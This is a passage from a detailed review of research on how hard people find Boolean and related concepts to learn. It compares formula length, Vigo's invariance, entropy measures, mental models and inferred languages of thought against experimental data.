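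Feldman, in *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning* (2000), revived the idea and gave it a much wider test. His measure was Boolean complexity, which counts the feature mentions in the shortest formula but not the words "and", "or" and "not" themselves. To find the length, one starts with any correct formula and shortens it:

(a and b) or (a and not b)

= a and (b or not b)

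= a

The first line has four mentions. Both halves contain a, so it can be factored out, just as xy + xz becomes x(y + z) in arithmetic. This gives "a and (b or not b)". The part in brackets is always true, so it can be dropped, leaving only a and a Boolean complexity of 1. The formula "(a and b) or (not a and not b)" also starts with four mentions, but it has no common factor and no shorter equivalent, so its complexity stays at 4.

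For all six types, the uncompressed formula lists four figures with three features each, so it has 12 feature mentions. In the Type V example, the description of the three remaining squares shortens to "square and not (white and small)", which has three mentions. The odd triangle adds three more, as "triangle and white and small", for a total of six. Types III and IV differ from Type V only in which triangle they add, so they also come to six.

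Type VI hardly shortens at all. Two of its members are squares and two are triangles, so the formula can mention each shape once instead of twice. The clause for the squares is "square and ((black and large) or (white and small))", and the triangles have a matching clause. Each clause has five mentions. A figure belongs to the group if it has an odd number of the properties square, black and large, so this is the same problem as the lamp that lights when an odd number of switches are up.

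The lengths for Types I to VI are therefore 1, 4, 6, 6, 6 and 10. With no adjustable parameters, they reproduce the 1961 order exactly, including the tie between Types III, IV and V. Feldman noted that Shepard and his colleagues had speculated about such a link, but that nobody had reported the exact match.

The match depends on which formulas are used. Finding the shortest formula is computationally intractable in general, so Feldman used factoring and other heuristics, which aren't guaranteed to find it. *A Note on the Complexity of Boolean Concepts* (Vigo, 2006) gives shorter formulas for some of the types, and with those the predicted order is wrong. The lengths also depend on allowing only "and", "or" and "not".

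### Forty-one kinds of amoeba

Feldman's larger contribution was to test many more categories. He sorted them into families by the number of features and the number of members in the smaller set, and tested every logically distinct type in six families, 41 types in all. With three features, there are 3 types with two members, 3 with three members, and the original 6 with four members. With four features, the corresponding numbers are 4, 6 and 19.

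The participants learned to recognise invented species of amoeba. The amoebas differed in the shape, size, shading and number of their nuclei, and the computer randomly assigned these features to the formula each time, so that no feature always had the same role. A screen showed every possible amoeba, with members of the species above and all the others below, for five seconds per amoeba in the smaller group. Then the amoebas appeared one at a time in random order, and the participant pressed a button to say whether each belonged to the species. In total, 215 people took part, with 20 to 57 working on each family, and each person saw every type in that family.

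People saw every type in two versions, except in the original family, where both sets have four members. The species was the smaller set in the "up" version and the larger set in the "down" version, a difference Feldman calls parity. Counting both versions, there were 76 conditions.

In every family, people did worse as Boolean complexity rose. Feldman fitted a straight line to the results and measured the fit with R², the share of the variation in scores that the line accounts for. When he averaged over the two versions, R² ranged from 0.37 in one family to 0.98 in two others. The high values call for some caution because two of the families contain only three types, and a line can easily pass close to three points.

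Across all 76 conditions, complexity and parity together explained about half the variance (R² = 0.50). Goodwin and Johnson-Laird put parity's share at almost 20% of the variance, which leaves roughly 30% for formula length. That is a substantial effect for a measure with no adjustable parameters, but a good deal weaker than the "law" Feldman announced, in which difficulty is "directly proportional" to Boolean complexity.

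Some of the shortfall may come from pooling the families. Feldman chose the study times to make the families equally hard, but he warns that they did so only approximately. The score a person can get without learning the concept also differs between families. If a species has two members out of 16 amoebas, a person who answers "non-member" every time gets 14 right, or 88%. With four members out of eight, the same strategy gets 50%. Comparisons within a family and version avoid this problem.

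Pooling cannot be the full explanation, because the fit fell as low as 0.37 even within a single family. Feldman acknowledged that much of the variation was unexplained, especially with four features and in the down versions, and attributed it to unknown strategies and processing factors. He also did not test formula length against other measures on the same data, although categories with long formulas also tend to have members that don't resemble one another and to require attention to more features.

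### The advantage of the smaller set

Boolean complexity also cannot explain the effect of parity, which is whether people see the up or down version of a category. Both versions divide the same amoebas into the same two sets, with the labels exchanged. Putting "not" in front of a formula for one set gives a formula for the other, and "not" does not count toward a formula's length, so the two versions always have the same Boolean complexity. But people did better on the up version, by a roughly constant amount at every level of complexity.

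Counting the extra "not" as one symbol would explain a constant penalty for the down version in terms of compression, but only if people describe the smaller set first and then negate that description. The formulas give no reason to start with the smaller set, since "A or B", which covers three of the four combinations of two features, is as short as "A and B", which covers one. So the penalty would have to come from a fact about learners that the theory doesn't contain.

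The standard explanation is that people concentrate on the smaller set. A result in *Subjective Complexity of Categories Defined over Three-Valued Features* (Aitkin and Feldman, 2006) fits this explanation. Fourteen students learned categories that split nine coloured shapes into sets of three and six or four and five. They again did better when the smaller set was labelled positive, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. In Feldman's amoeba experiment the sets could be as uneven as two and 14, which gives people much more reason to focus on the smaller one.

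Parity also changes how to interpret the old finding that people learn "and" more easily than "or". Both rules separate one of the four combinations of two features from the other three, but "A and B" labels the single combination positive, while "A or B" labels the three positive. Feldman therefore treats them as the up and down versions of one category, with a complexity of 2. On this view, "and" is easier because its positive set is smaller, so the finding no longer counts against length as a measure of other differences in difficulty. He adds that the lengths of Neisser and Weene's rules (1, 2 and 4) roughly follow the observed order of difficulty once one allows for parity.

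This is a fair answer to the claim that length and difficulty are unrelated. But it leaves the advantage of "and" over "or" unexplained, because that advantage is now part of a parity effect that length cannot explain either.

### Allies and enemies on a grid

Boolean complexity applies only to features with two values, but many features, such as height, vary continuously. Fass and Feldman (2002), in *Categorization Under Complexity*, used MDL to extend the approach to continuous features. Participants played a video game in which they had to destroy enemy spaceships and land allied ones. The ships differed in the height of a tube and the radius of a pod, and the researchers divided the square formed by these two measurements into a four-by-four grid. In each game, ships from four of the 16 cells belonged to one side and the rest to the other. The 12 arrangements ranged from a compact block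 of cells to highly irregular scatters. Fourteen people played all 12 games, for five minutes per game.

The coding language describes a category with rectangles. A rectangle on the grid can have ten different sizes, from a single cell to the whole grid. The code treats all ten sizes as equally likely, and all positions of a given size as equally likely too. A rectangle whose size has N possible positions then has a probability of 1/(10N) and takes log₂(10N) bits:

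- A block of two by two cells has nine possible positions, so it takes log₂ 90, or about 6.5 bits.
- A pair of adjacent cells has 24 positions and takes log₂ 240, or 7.9 bits, so two separate pairs take 15.8.
- A single cell has 16 positions and takes log₂ 160, or 7.3 bits, so four separate cells take 29.3.

Describing a scattered category often takes fewer bits if the description starts with a rectangle larger than the category. As in any two-part code, L(H) is the number of bits used to describe the rectangle, and L(D|H) is the number used to locate the right cells inside it. Locating them there takes fewer bits than locating them on the whole grid. Fass and Feldman searched for the combination with the smallest total. These minimums ranged from 6.3 bits for the simplest category to 26.9 for the most complex, and for most categories the best rectangles covered more than the category itself.

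Players were worse at telling the two sides apart as description length grew. A linear fit gave an R² of 0.38. This figure covers 168 scores, one for each player in each game, so it includes differences between players as well as between categories and is not directly comparable with the 0.50 from the amoebas. The result extends the relationship to shapes for which no short logical formula was available.

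Fass and Feldman also used the code to predict individual decisions. After each ship, they found the hypothesis that gave the shortest description of everything the player had seen so far and used it to predict the player's next response. The correlation between predicted and actual responses was statistically reliable in all 12 games, but it ranged from 0.51 down to 0.05, which accounts for 0.25% of the variation. The lowest correlation was in the game with the longest description. The theory was thus better at predicting which games would be hard than what people would do in them.

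Description length depends on the choice of rectangles here as much as it depends on the choice of "and", "or" and "not" for the amoebas. A category that runs diagonally across the grid took 25 bits, almost the maximum, though English can describe it with a short phrase like "the ships whose pods are wide when their tubes are tall". Fass and Feldman acknowledge that the mind's own code is "still to be discovered".

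### Learning a category from examples

Their paper concludes, "That which is incompressible is, in turn, incomprehensible." The experiments support a narrower statement. *The Simplicity Principle in Human Concept Learning*, Feldman's 2003 review of this research, reports as the main finding that people have more trouble learning more complex concepts. The amoeba watchers and the spaceship players had to discover the rule for themselves. The scores don't show whether a person who did badly failed to find a pattern in the 10 or 20 seconds available, or found it and then forgot it or applied it wrongly.

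People can also learn a category without finding its shortest formula. Goodwin and Johnson-Laird report an experiment in which people learned which positions of three switches turned on a light, and then described what they had learned. Only 2% of the descriptions were the shortest possible Boolean ones.

A 1962 study by Neisser and Weene suggested that people do not always best understand the rules they learn fastest. De Luna recounts that its participants seemed to have a better verbal understanding of complex rules such as "either/or" than of some simpler rules that they learned faster. *Information Acquisition Under Resource Limitations in a Noisy Environment* (2020) similarly suggests that how hard a concept is to learn may differ from how hard it is to work with. The clearest case is Type VI, which was the hardest of the six to learn from examples, even though a person who hears the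 odd-number rule can sort all eight figures by counting.

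## Concept learning, 2003–2015: where formula length fails

Feldman matched the 1961 order of difficulty with six formula lengths (1, 4, 6, 6, 6 and 10), but two of them are too high. For Types III and IV, his heuristics stopped before reaching the shortest formula. The error is small and anyone can check it by hand, but the exact match depended on it.

### A shorter formula for Type III

In the Type III example, group A consists of the squares, except that the small black triangle replaces the small white square. Feldman's heuristic treats this as a rule with an exception, "(square and not (white and small)) or (triangle and black and small)", which mentions features six times. A shorter formula, "(large and square) or (small and black)", uses only shape to classify large figures and only colour to classify small ones.

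| Figure | In group A? | Large and square | Small and black | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large black square | Yes | True | False | True |
| Small black square | Yes | False | True | True |
| Large white square | Yes | True | False | True |
| Small white square | No | False | False | False |
| Large black triangle | No | False | False | False |
| Small black triangle | Yes | False | True | True |
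| Large white triangle | No | False | False | False |
| Small white triangle | No | False | False | False |

The formula is true of exactly the four members and has four mentions. No formula made from "and", "or" and "not" can have fewer. Enlarging the small white square makes it a member, and enlarging the small black triangle makes it a non-member, so the formula has to mention size once for each direction, and it also has to mention shape and colour. In Type V, a formula has to mention all three features once for each direction, so the minimum is six, as Feldman thought. In Type IV, the members are the figures with at least two of the properties square, black and large, and "(square and black) or (large and (square or black))" describes them with five mentions.

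In his 2006 note, Vigo found shorter formulas with a procedure based on the Quine–McCluskey method, a standard way to simplify Boolean expressions. Shafat and Levin (2012), in *Recognition vs Reverse Engineering in Boolean Concepts Learning*, list the corrected lengths as 1, 4, 4, 5, 6 and 10. Goodwin and Johnson-Laird give the same numbers and cite four works that had noticed the problem.

The corrected lengths predict that Types II and III are equally hard, Type IV is harder, and Type V is harder still. In the 1961 results, Type II was easier than Type III, and Types III, IV and V were about equally hard. The corrected lengths still rank Type I easiest and Type VI hardest, but they get the middle of the order wrong, and Feldman's match had been impressive because it got the middle right.

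The correction matters much less across a wider range of categories. Vigo (2009), in *Categorical invariance and structural complexity in human concept learning*, reports that Feldman's lengths were too high for nine of his 41 types of amoeba category. Feldman's lengths account for 45% of the variance in people's scores on the 41 types, and Vigo's corrected lengths account for 42%.

The uncorrected lengths fit slightly better, so a defender could argue that learners also miss the shortest formula in roughly the way the heuristic does. But Feldman didn't choose the heuristic as a model of learners, and according to Vigo he later accepted that it may not be psychologically plausible. The argument would also change the claim, because difficulty would then depend on the length of whatever description a particular search procedure finds.

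The choice of connectives weakens formula length as a predictor of difficulty far more than the arithmetic does. If the coding language also contains "either … or …, but not both", the lengths for Types I to VI become 1, 2, 4, 5, 3 and 3, which makes Type VI, the type people find hardest, shorter than Types III and IV. There is no obvious reason to leave this connective out, since Shafat and Levin cite research suggesting that people acquire it at least as easily as ordinary "or".

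### A second order of difficulty

Researchers have also found an order different from the 1961 one. *Complexity Measures and Concept Learning* (Pape, Kurtz and Sayama, 2014) collects results that point to the order I, IV, III, V, II, VI, from easiest to hardest. The largest change is to Type II, which moves from second place to fifth.

The full order appears in the 1996 experiment by Nosofsky and Palmeri, who used features that are hard to see separately, such as the brightness, hue and saturation of a colour. Someone looking at a patch of colour can't easily attend to its brightness while ignoring its hue. Shepard and his colleagues had also predicted this order from a different task, by recording which figures people confused while learning a separate name for each.

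Results from other learners support only part of the second order. Four rhesus monkeys found Type II harder than the average of Types III, IV and V. In a 2008 study by Minda and colleagues, children aged three, five and eight learned Types I to IV and found Type II the hardest, with no significant difference between Types III and IV. Pape and colleagues call the second order "general" and the 1961 order "paradigm-specific", because the latter appears only when adults classify things with easily separated features. The monkey and child results agree about Type II, but they don't quite justify the name "general".

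The second order also ranks the types by how similar the members of a group are, except that Types II and VI tie on similarity. Learners who can't or don't pick out single features seem to rely on overall resemblance, and a short formula doesn't help them. Neither Feldman's lengths nor the corrected ones can produce this order, because in both sets the formula for Type II is at least as short as those for Types III, IV and V.

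Even when adults learn categories with easily separated features, the advantage of Type II is less secure than it once seemed. Kenneth Kurtz and colleagues (2013) reviewed the earlier literature and ran new experiments. According to Pape and colleagues' summary, Type II was no easier than Types III, IV and V unless the instructions encouraged people to look for rules or attend to particular features. Scores for Type II also fell into two clusters, because some people learned it very fast and others quite slowly. Levering, Conaway and Kurtz (2019) likewise describe Type II, the "either … or …, but not both" problem, as "highly amenable to human learning" and say that people sometimes learn it quite rapidly.

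An average over two such clusters depends on how many people are in each, so sound experiments with different instructions or participants can produce different difficulty orders. This is a problem for any theory that assigns Type II a single level of difficulty. It partly supports the corrected lengths, which predict a tie between Types II and III but still make Type V harder than both.

### Measuring what survives a change

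Vigo proposed a measure that doesn't use length. For each feature, it gives the share of a group's members that turn into members of the same group when that feature is changed. In the Type II example, group A contains the black squares and the white triangles. Changing the size of each figure gives the same four figures, so the share for size is 1. Changing the shape gives black triangles and white squares, none of which belong to the group, so the share for shape is 0. The share for colour is also 0.

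Vigo combines the shares for the separate features, s₁, s₂ and so on, into one number for invariance:

Φ = √(s₁² + s₂² + … ).

For Type II, Φ is √(1 + 0 + 0) = 1. Structural complexity is p / (Φ + 1), where p is the number of members, so Type II has a complexity of 4 / 2 = 2. In Type I, every member stays in the group under two of the three changes, so the complexity is 4 / (√2 + 1), or 1.66. In Type III, half the members stay in the group under each change, which gives 2.14. In Type VI, any single change removes every member, and the complexity is 4.

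Because the formula includes the number of members, this measure also predicts that "A and B" is easier to learn than "A or B", which Boolean complexity left unexplained. "A and B" has one member and a complexity of 1, while "A or B" has three members, two of which stay in the category after each change, and a complexity of 1.54. Vigo's measure is weaker as an account of the mental process of learning. He suggests that people might compare a set of objects with a changed copy of it, but doesn't specify how they would learn a category that way.

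### How much uncertainty remains

Pape and colleagues start from a different question: if a learner knows only some of a figure's features, how uncertain is its group? They measure the uncertainty with Shannon's entropy. If a share p of the figures that fit what the learner knows belong to group A, the uncertainty in bits is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

This equals one bit when half the figures belong, and zero when all or none do. The researchers calculate it for a learner who knows none of the features, then one, two and all three, and add up the results. In the Type II example it works out as follows:

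- With no features known, half the figures belong to group A, so the uncertainty is 1 bit.
- With one feature known, it is still 1 bit. Half the squares belong, for instance, and so do half the large figures.
- With two features known, the result depends on which two. Shape and colour settle the matter and leave 0 bits. Shape and size leave 1 bit, as do colour and size.
- With all three known, nothing is uncertain.

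In Type II, a learner who can choose the most useful features faces 1 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 2 bits of uncertainty, where the terms are the bits left when zero, one, two and three features are known. For a learner who can't choose, the third term is the average over the three pairs of features, two thirds of a bit, which raises the total to 2.67. In Type IV all features are equally useful, so both learners face 1 + 0.81 + 0.5 + 0 = 2.31 bits. Type II is therefore easier than Type IV for the first learner and harder for the second. Over all six types, the minimum gives the 1961 order, including the tie between Types III, IV and V, and the average gives the second order.

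The result is elegant, but Pape and colleagues knew both orders when they built the measure, and only the sum over all the steps reproduces them. They also suggest that Type II learners form two clusters because people who test pairs of features learn it faster than people who test one at a time. In Type II, one feature alone gives no information about the category, as in Type VI, but the right two determine it as fully as in Type I. This explanation of the clusters is more speculative but worth testing.

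### Counting possibilities

Goodwin and Johnson-Laird propose that people represent a category as a list of possibilities, called mental models, and that difficulty depends on how many models they must keep in mind. A learner starts with one model for each member and merges models that differ only in an irrelevant feature. In the Type III example, the large black square and the large white square merge into "large square", and the two small black figures into "small black figure", which leaves two models. Type I needs one model, and Type VI needs four because none of its members merge.

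| Type | Corrected formula length | Vigo's structural complexity | Least uncertainty (bits) | Average uncertainty (bits) | Mental models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1 | 1.66 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1 |
| II | 4 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.67 | 2 |
| III | 4 | 2.14 | 2.31 | 2.37 | 2 |
| IV | 5 | 2.14 | 2.31 | 2.31 | 3 |
| V | 6 | 2.34 | 2.31 | 2.60 | 3 |
| VI | 10 | 4.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 4 |

Mental model theory ranks Types II and III equally, as the corrected lengths do. The two agree because mental models resemble formulas that list alternatives joined by "or", a resemblance Goodwin and Johnson-Laird acknowledge. The number of models can be read as a description length in a restricted coding language, where length is counted in alternatives instead of feature mentions.

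Feldman's own replacement for Boolean complexity, the algebraic complexity he published in 2006, is still a length. It represents a category as a set of rules of the form "if a figure is white, it is not small". Aitkin and Feldman's version counts the feature mentions in the complete set. With their three-valued features, it explained 6% of the variation in scores for one family of categories and 11% for the other. Some of that variation came from differences between participants, which no measure of the categories could explain, but the percentages are still low. Aitkin and Feldman argue that the preference for simplicity is "more basic than any of these particulars", provided there is some way to measure simplicity. But if researchers can always replace a failed measure with another measure of simplicity, no result could refute the general principle.

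### The measures on the same data

Several researchers have fitted their measures to the 76 conditions of Feldman's amoeba experiment, so the measures can be compared directly. Goodwin and Johnson-Laird report that mental models explain 57% of the variance, algebraic complexity about 50% and Vigo's structural complexity 42%. Formula length without parity explains roughly 30%. When Goodwin and Johnson-Laird entered mental models and algebraic complexity together, each explained some variance that the other did not. Vigo's measure does better on the 41 types without their reversed versions, explaining 64% of the variance, compared with 42% for the corrected lengths.

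Formula length appears to be a much stronger predictor in data that Vigo published in 2013. Undergraduates at Ohio University learned to classify pictures of flasks that varied in colour, size, shape and neck width. Pape and colleagues compared the measures on these results, one family at a time, after averaging over the two versions of each category. The table gives R², and its last column is for a 2013 revision of Vigo's invariance measure.

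| Features, members | Types in family | Formula length | Least uncertainty | Vigo's revised measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2 | 3 | 0.995 | 0.994 | 0.910 |
| 3, 3 | 3 | 0.930 | 0.930 | 0.925 |
| 3, 4 | 6 | 0.965 | 0.877 | 0.920 |
| 4, 2 | 4 | 0.912 | 0.765 | 0.835 |
| 4, 3 | 6 | 0.978 | 0.891 | 0.945 |
| 4, 4 | 19 | 0.686 | 0.915 | 0.845 |

Formula length does clearly worst of the three measures in the last family, which has 19 types. It is best or joint best in the other five families, but those have only three to six types each, too few to separate the measures. The comparison also used Feldman's published lengths, including their errors, which overstates how well formula length does in the family of the six Shepard types. Vigo's measure also had an advantage, because it had a parameter fitted separately to each family.

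In the small family of concepts with four features and two members, people found it easier to learn a pair of flasks that differed in all four features than a pair that differed in three. Yet the first pair has the longer shortest formula, with eight feature mentions to the second pair's seven. Pape and colleagues suspect that with only two members people don't look for a rule and simply memorise the pair.

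### Does the reader of an explanation look for rules?

The best defence of formula length is that it works for adults who can separate the features and are trying to find a rule, even if it fails for monkeys, children and shades of colour. A person reading an explanation is in much the same position as those adults, because the features have names and the explanation states a rule. The experiments by Kurtz and colleagues give this defence some support, since the advantage of Type II returned when participants were told to look for rules.

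That advantage doesn't require short formulas, however. In the Type II example a learner can ignore size, and both Vigo's measure and the least-uncertainty measure treat the category as simpler for that reason, without counting symbols. Type II's corrected formula is no shorter than Type III's. If rule-seeking adults find Type II easier than Type III, formula length fails to predict the difference in the condition where it is supposed to apply.

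Shafat and Levin tested thirty first-year engineering students who had all passed a course in logic design. The students had five minutes per problem to find out which switch settings on a simulated box lit a bulb and to write a Boolean expression for those settings. 40% of them failed on a Type V rule, which has six mentions in its shortest form, but only 10% failed on two four-switch rules with nine mentions each. When the students had to describe patterns of shapes in as few mentions as possible, 40% succeeded with the Type V pattern, compared with 80% and 70% for the two longer ones. Vigo's structural complexity also gets this comparison wrong, with 2.34 for the Type V rule and 4.48 for each of the others. The sample is small and covers only nine rules, but the results count against the idea that formula length predicts difficulty well for trained adults.

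People who look for rules also don't confine themselves to "and", "or" and "not". In Goodwin and Johnson-Laird's switch experiments, participants described what they had learned with phrases such as "in the same position", or by counting the switches turned to the right. One rule should have been difficult according to every theory, but it was easy because people could describe the switches as "all on or all off". With three switches, the shortest and/or/not formula for that condition needs six mentions of a switch. The corrected minimal lengths failed to predict how hard the problems were.

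All these participants had to discover the rule, whereas a reader is given it. Goodwin and Johnson-Laird also describe experiments closer to reading, in which people saw a description and listed the things it covered. One description was "It's red and it's square, or else it's red", where "or else" means that exactly one of the two parts is true. Most people listed red squares and red things in general. But a red square makes both parts true, so the description covers only red things that are not square. People did reliably better when "green" replaced "square", although both descriptions mention features three times and have the same logical form, because they know that a thing of one colour can't be both red and green.

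## Inferring the language people think in, 2008–2026

When formula length fails to predict which concepts people find hard, a defender of length can reply that researchers measured it in the wrong language. Instead of assuming a coding language, researchers can infer one from what people find easy to learn. They hope to find a language of thought, a hypothesised internal language in which people compose concepts from basic operations. *Towards a more flexible Language of Thought* (Tano, Romano and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual procedure, which researchers also use for sequences and shapes. They pick a candidate language, find the shortest formula in it for each concept, and compare the lengths with how hard people find the concepts. Then they try other languages and keep the one that matches best.

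### What "exclusive or" would make easy

The operation that causes the most trouble is "exclusive or" (XOR), which means "either … or …, but not both". A chain of XORs is true when an odd number of its parts are true, so "square XOR black XOR large" describes the Type VI example, and this formula is shorter than those for Types III and IV. If people had XOR as a basic mental operation and found short formulas easy, they should learn Type VI more easily than Types III and IV, but they find it the hardest of the six types.

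Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2016), in *The Logical Primitives of Thought*, use this kind of mismatch to infer which logical operations are basic in people's internal language. If people learn "red or square" more easily than "red or square, but not both", that is evidence that their language has no basic XOR. This argument assumes that difficulty follows description length in some language. Someone who doubts that assumption could equally treat the Type VI result as evidence that description length doesn't predict difficulty.

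The choice of operations greatly affects description length. Four two-valued features give 16 possible objects and 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible categories. *Cognitive Thermometers* (Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik, 2026) compares three languages that can each express all of these categories. With nine operations, no category needs more than eight symbols. With only NAND ("not both"), some need 16, and with only "or" and "not", some need 35. NAND can express everything that "and", "or" and "not" can, but with more symbols. For example, "A or B" becomes "(A NAND A) NAND (B NAND B)".

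### A learner that counts bits

To compare languages, researchers need a model of how a person with a given language would learn. *A Rational Analysis of Rule-based Concept Learning* (Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2008) built one from a grammar that generates rules through a series of choices. Each rule is a list of alternatives joined by "or", and each alternative is a list of conditions joined by "and". The choices are whether to add another alternative, whether to add another condition to an alternative, and which feature and then which value to use in each condition.

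Every choice has a probability, and multiplying these gives the prior probability of the rule. Longer rules take more choices, so they have lower priors. The model doesn't fix the probabilities of the choices in advance but averages over all possible values. For example, a rule with one alternative takes one "add" and one "stop". If the chance of "add" is p, the average of p(1 − p) over all values of p is 1/6. With four features, the prior of the rule "feature 1 is 0" is

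1/6 (one alternative) × 1/6 (one condition) × 1/4 (which feature) × 1/2 (which value) = 1/288.

A rule's description length is the negative logarithm of its prior, so this rule takes 8.2 bits. (The paper prints a prior of 0.0017, but its own factors multiply to twice that.) The rule "features 1 and 3 are both 0, or features 2 and 4 are both 0" has a prior of 5.9 × 10⁻⁸ and takes 24.0 bits.

These lengths depend on which features a rule repeats as well as on the number of feature mentions, because a feature becomes more probable under the grammar once the rule has used it. If the 24-bit rule used feature 1 in place of feature 2, it would still have four mentions but would take only 22.6 bits. For the same reason, the shortest rule for Type II is about 0.4 bits shorter than the one for Type III, although both mention features four times.

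The learner also allows exceptions to a rule. Each example that contradicts the rule multiplies its probability by e^−b, where b is a parameter the researchers adjust. This adds 1.44b bits to the description, and these extra bits correspond to L(D|H) in MDL. In an experiment by Medin and Schaffer, for instance, people learned two categories from nine examples. The rule "feature 1 is 0" classifies seven of them correctly, while the 24-bit rule classifies all nine correctly.

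- If b is 1, the short rule costs 8.2 + 2.9 = 11.1 bits in total, far less than 24.0.
- If b is 6, the short rule costs 8.2 + 17.3 = 25.5 bits, and the long rule wins.

Showing the learner the same examples several times has the same effect as raising b. The model therefore begins with short, rough rules and moves to longer, more accurate ones. McKinley and Nosofsky found in 1993 that people make a similar shift.

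With b set to 3, the model predicts error rates of 0%, 17%, 24%, 24%, 25% and 48% for Types I to VI, which is close to the 1961 order. Corrected formula lengths get the middle of that order wrong. The model does better partly because it combines many rules, including imperfect ones. Types IV and V have short rules that are usually right but none that is always right, and Type VI has neither kind. With b set to 1, Type II becomes harder than Types III, IV and V, as it is for monkeys and for people who classify shades of colour. Goodman and colleagues say this may be an accident.

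The model also reproduced how people classified all 16 possible objects, seven of them new, in a repeat of Medin and Schaffer's experiment (R² = 0.98). It had one adjustable parameter, while a rival rule-based model that fitted equally well had up to nine. But Goodman and colleagues chose the rules' format themselves and didn't compare it with others.

### What does "wudsy" mean?

Piantadosi and colleagues made that comparison with a similar learner and much more data. They recruited 1,596 people online and asked them to work out the meaning of "wudsy", a word in an alien language. On each of 25 turns, a person saw a set of one to five objects that varied in shape, colour and size, judged which ones were wudsy, and then saw the right answers. The answers stayed on the screen, so people didn't have to remember them. People were right 78% of the time, compared with 56% for guessing "yes" at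 the correct rate.

The word had 108 possible meanings, from "circle" to "same shape as exactly one other blue object". A later analysis of the same data, *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models* (2026), counts 34 that need only Boolean operations on an object's own features. The others depend on what else is in the set. People also wrote down what they thought the word meant, but often ambiguously. Many wrote "tallest" whether or not the concept allowed ties, so the number of words they used would be a poor guide to the concept they had in mind.

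For each concept there were two sequences of sets, and about 20 people saw each one. The researchers fitted the model to the responses to one sequence and then calculated how probable it made the responses to the other. The logarithm of that probability is the score, and a score closer to zero is better. The fitting sets a price in bits for each operation and feature, along with a few parameters for noise and memory. These are some of the results for the Boolean concepts:

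| Operations in the language | Score | R², individual responses | R², average accuracy on each concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| And, or, not, implies, if and only if | −16,297 | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| And, or, not, if and only if | −16,305 | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| Alternatives made of conditions (the 2008 format) | −16,344 | 0.89 | 0.66 |
| And, or, not | −16,427 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| NAND only | −16,816 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
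| As in the first row, but with all rules equally probable | −19,122 | 0.77 | 0.06 |
| No rules, only similarity to earlier examples | −23,634 | 0.55 | 0.15 |

The best language has more operations than it needs, since "and", "or" and "not" can express the other two. One of those two is "A if and only if B", which is true when both parts are true or both are false. XOR is its negation, so the best language can express XOR almost as briefly as if XOR were a basic operation. That seems to conflict with the argument from Type VI, but none of the 108 concepts is a chain of XORs like Type VI. Even for the simple XOR concepts, the extra operation changed the predicted learning curves only slightly.

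Fitting a probability to each operation also makes it less clear what it means for a language to include one, because whether people have an operation becomes a matter of how many bits it adds to a rule. In the best language, "implies" has a probability of about 0.001, so using it adds about ten bits. The researchers estimate that a rule containing it needs to get 10 to 15 more objects right to make up for the added length.

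The evidence for a rich language is weaker than the ranking suggests. A cautious statistical test found no reliable difference between the best language and one with only "and", "or" and "not", and the order of the top four languages changed between repeated runs. The test did rule out NAND as an equally good account.

The last column matters more for the claim about description length. When the model treats all rules as equally probable, it explains 6% of the variance in how well people did on each concept. With the same operations and a preference for shorter rules, it explains 60%. This is strong evidence that description length in a suitable language is related to difficulty. But a language with only "and", "or" and "not" explains 70%, so the language that best predicts people's individual answers is not the one that best predicts which concepts they find hard.

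To model all 108 concepts, the researchers added every combination of four groups of operations to the best Boolean language, which gave 16 languages. The best of these included "there exists", "for all" and "there is at most one", which are called first-order quantifiers because they range over objects. It explained 66% of the variance in individual responses and 78% of the variance in average accuracy, compared with 58% and 71% for the Boolean language alone. Its lead over the other 15 was statistically reliable. Second-order quantifiers range over properties, as in "there is a colour that all the objects share". Adding a simplified version of them lowered the scores of all eight languages tested without them.

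Much of this advantage comes from a few concepts. People fairly quickly learned "there is another object of the same colour", which a Boolean language cannot express. But they never mastered most of the concepts that require quantifiers, and their mistakes were often consistent with a simpler Boolean rule, which languages with or without quantifiers can express.

*More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models* suggests that inference over logical rules may not fully explain people's answers. It reports that fine-tuning a model on those answers gave more weight to the simplest hypotheses: that everything is wudsy, that nothing is, or that a single feature determines what is. People may favour very short rules even more than the fitted penalties for complexity imply.

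### Can learning data identify the language?

Data from nearly 1,600 people were not enough to separate the top Boolean languages. In *The Boolean Language of Thought is recoverable from learning data*, Carcassi and Szymanik (2023) studied whether such experiments could ever do so. They simulated learners whose language they knew, and checked whether an experimenter could identify that language from the learners' answers alone.

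Szymanik's lecture slides, *Abstracting (in) the Language of Thought*, describe simulations with 358 candidate languages. Each language could express all 65,536 categories, but not if any of its operations were removed. In one design, simulated learners saw between one and 15 members of a category and judged whether the remaining objects belonged to it. In another, they judged all 16 objects one at a time, learning the right answer after each. Recovery of the true language improved with more participants, a stronger preference for short formulas, and fewer operations in that language. In the second design, with a strong preference for short formulas, the experimenter recovered most of the languages and seldom picked a wrong one. Choosing the most informative object to show next did not help.

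The 2023 paper concludes that experiments could in principle recover "the vast majority" of Boolean languages. *Cognitive Thermometers*, which Szymanik co-wrote, reports that well under one per cent of the same study's simulated experiments succeeded. Both can be true if the percentage covers every simulation, including the many with few participants or a weak preference for short formulas, while the earlier conclusion is about what the best designs can do. Researchers can add participants, but they cannot strengthen people's preference for short formulas.

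Recovering a language from real experiments is also harder than from simulated ones. The simulated learners followed the length-based model exactly, and nobody knows how closely people do. The candidate languages had no redundant operations, so the best language in the wudsy experiment was not among them. That language has five operations, and languages with more operations were harder to recover.

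Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik conclude that researchers should measure how easily neural networks learn a concept instead of choosing a language to express it in. Their main example is quantifiers. Networks learn "at least 4", which stays true if more things are added, faster than "at least 6 or at most 2", which can switch from true to false and back. Natural languages tend to have single words only for quantifiers that stay true when things are added, or that stay true when things are removed, such as "at most 3". In the study, ease of learning was much more closely related to this property than formula length was, and adding length explained very little more.

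That is evidence about which meanings get their own words, and only indirectly about which ones an individual finds hard. For Boolean categories, *Neural Networks Track the Logical Complexity of Boolean Concepts* (2022) found that networks and formula lengths make similar predictions about learning effort, but that how closely they agree varies considerably with the operations the language includes.

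### Is the inference circular?

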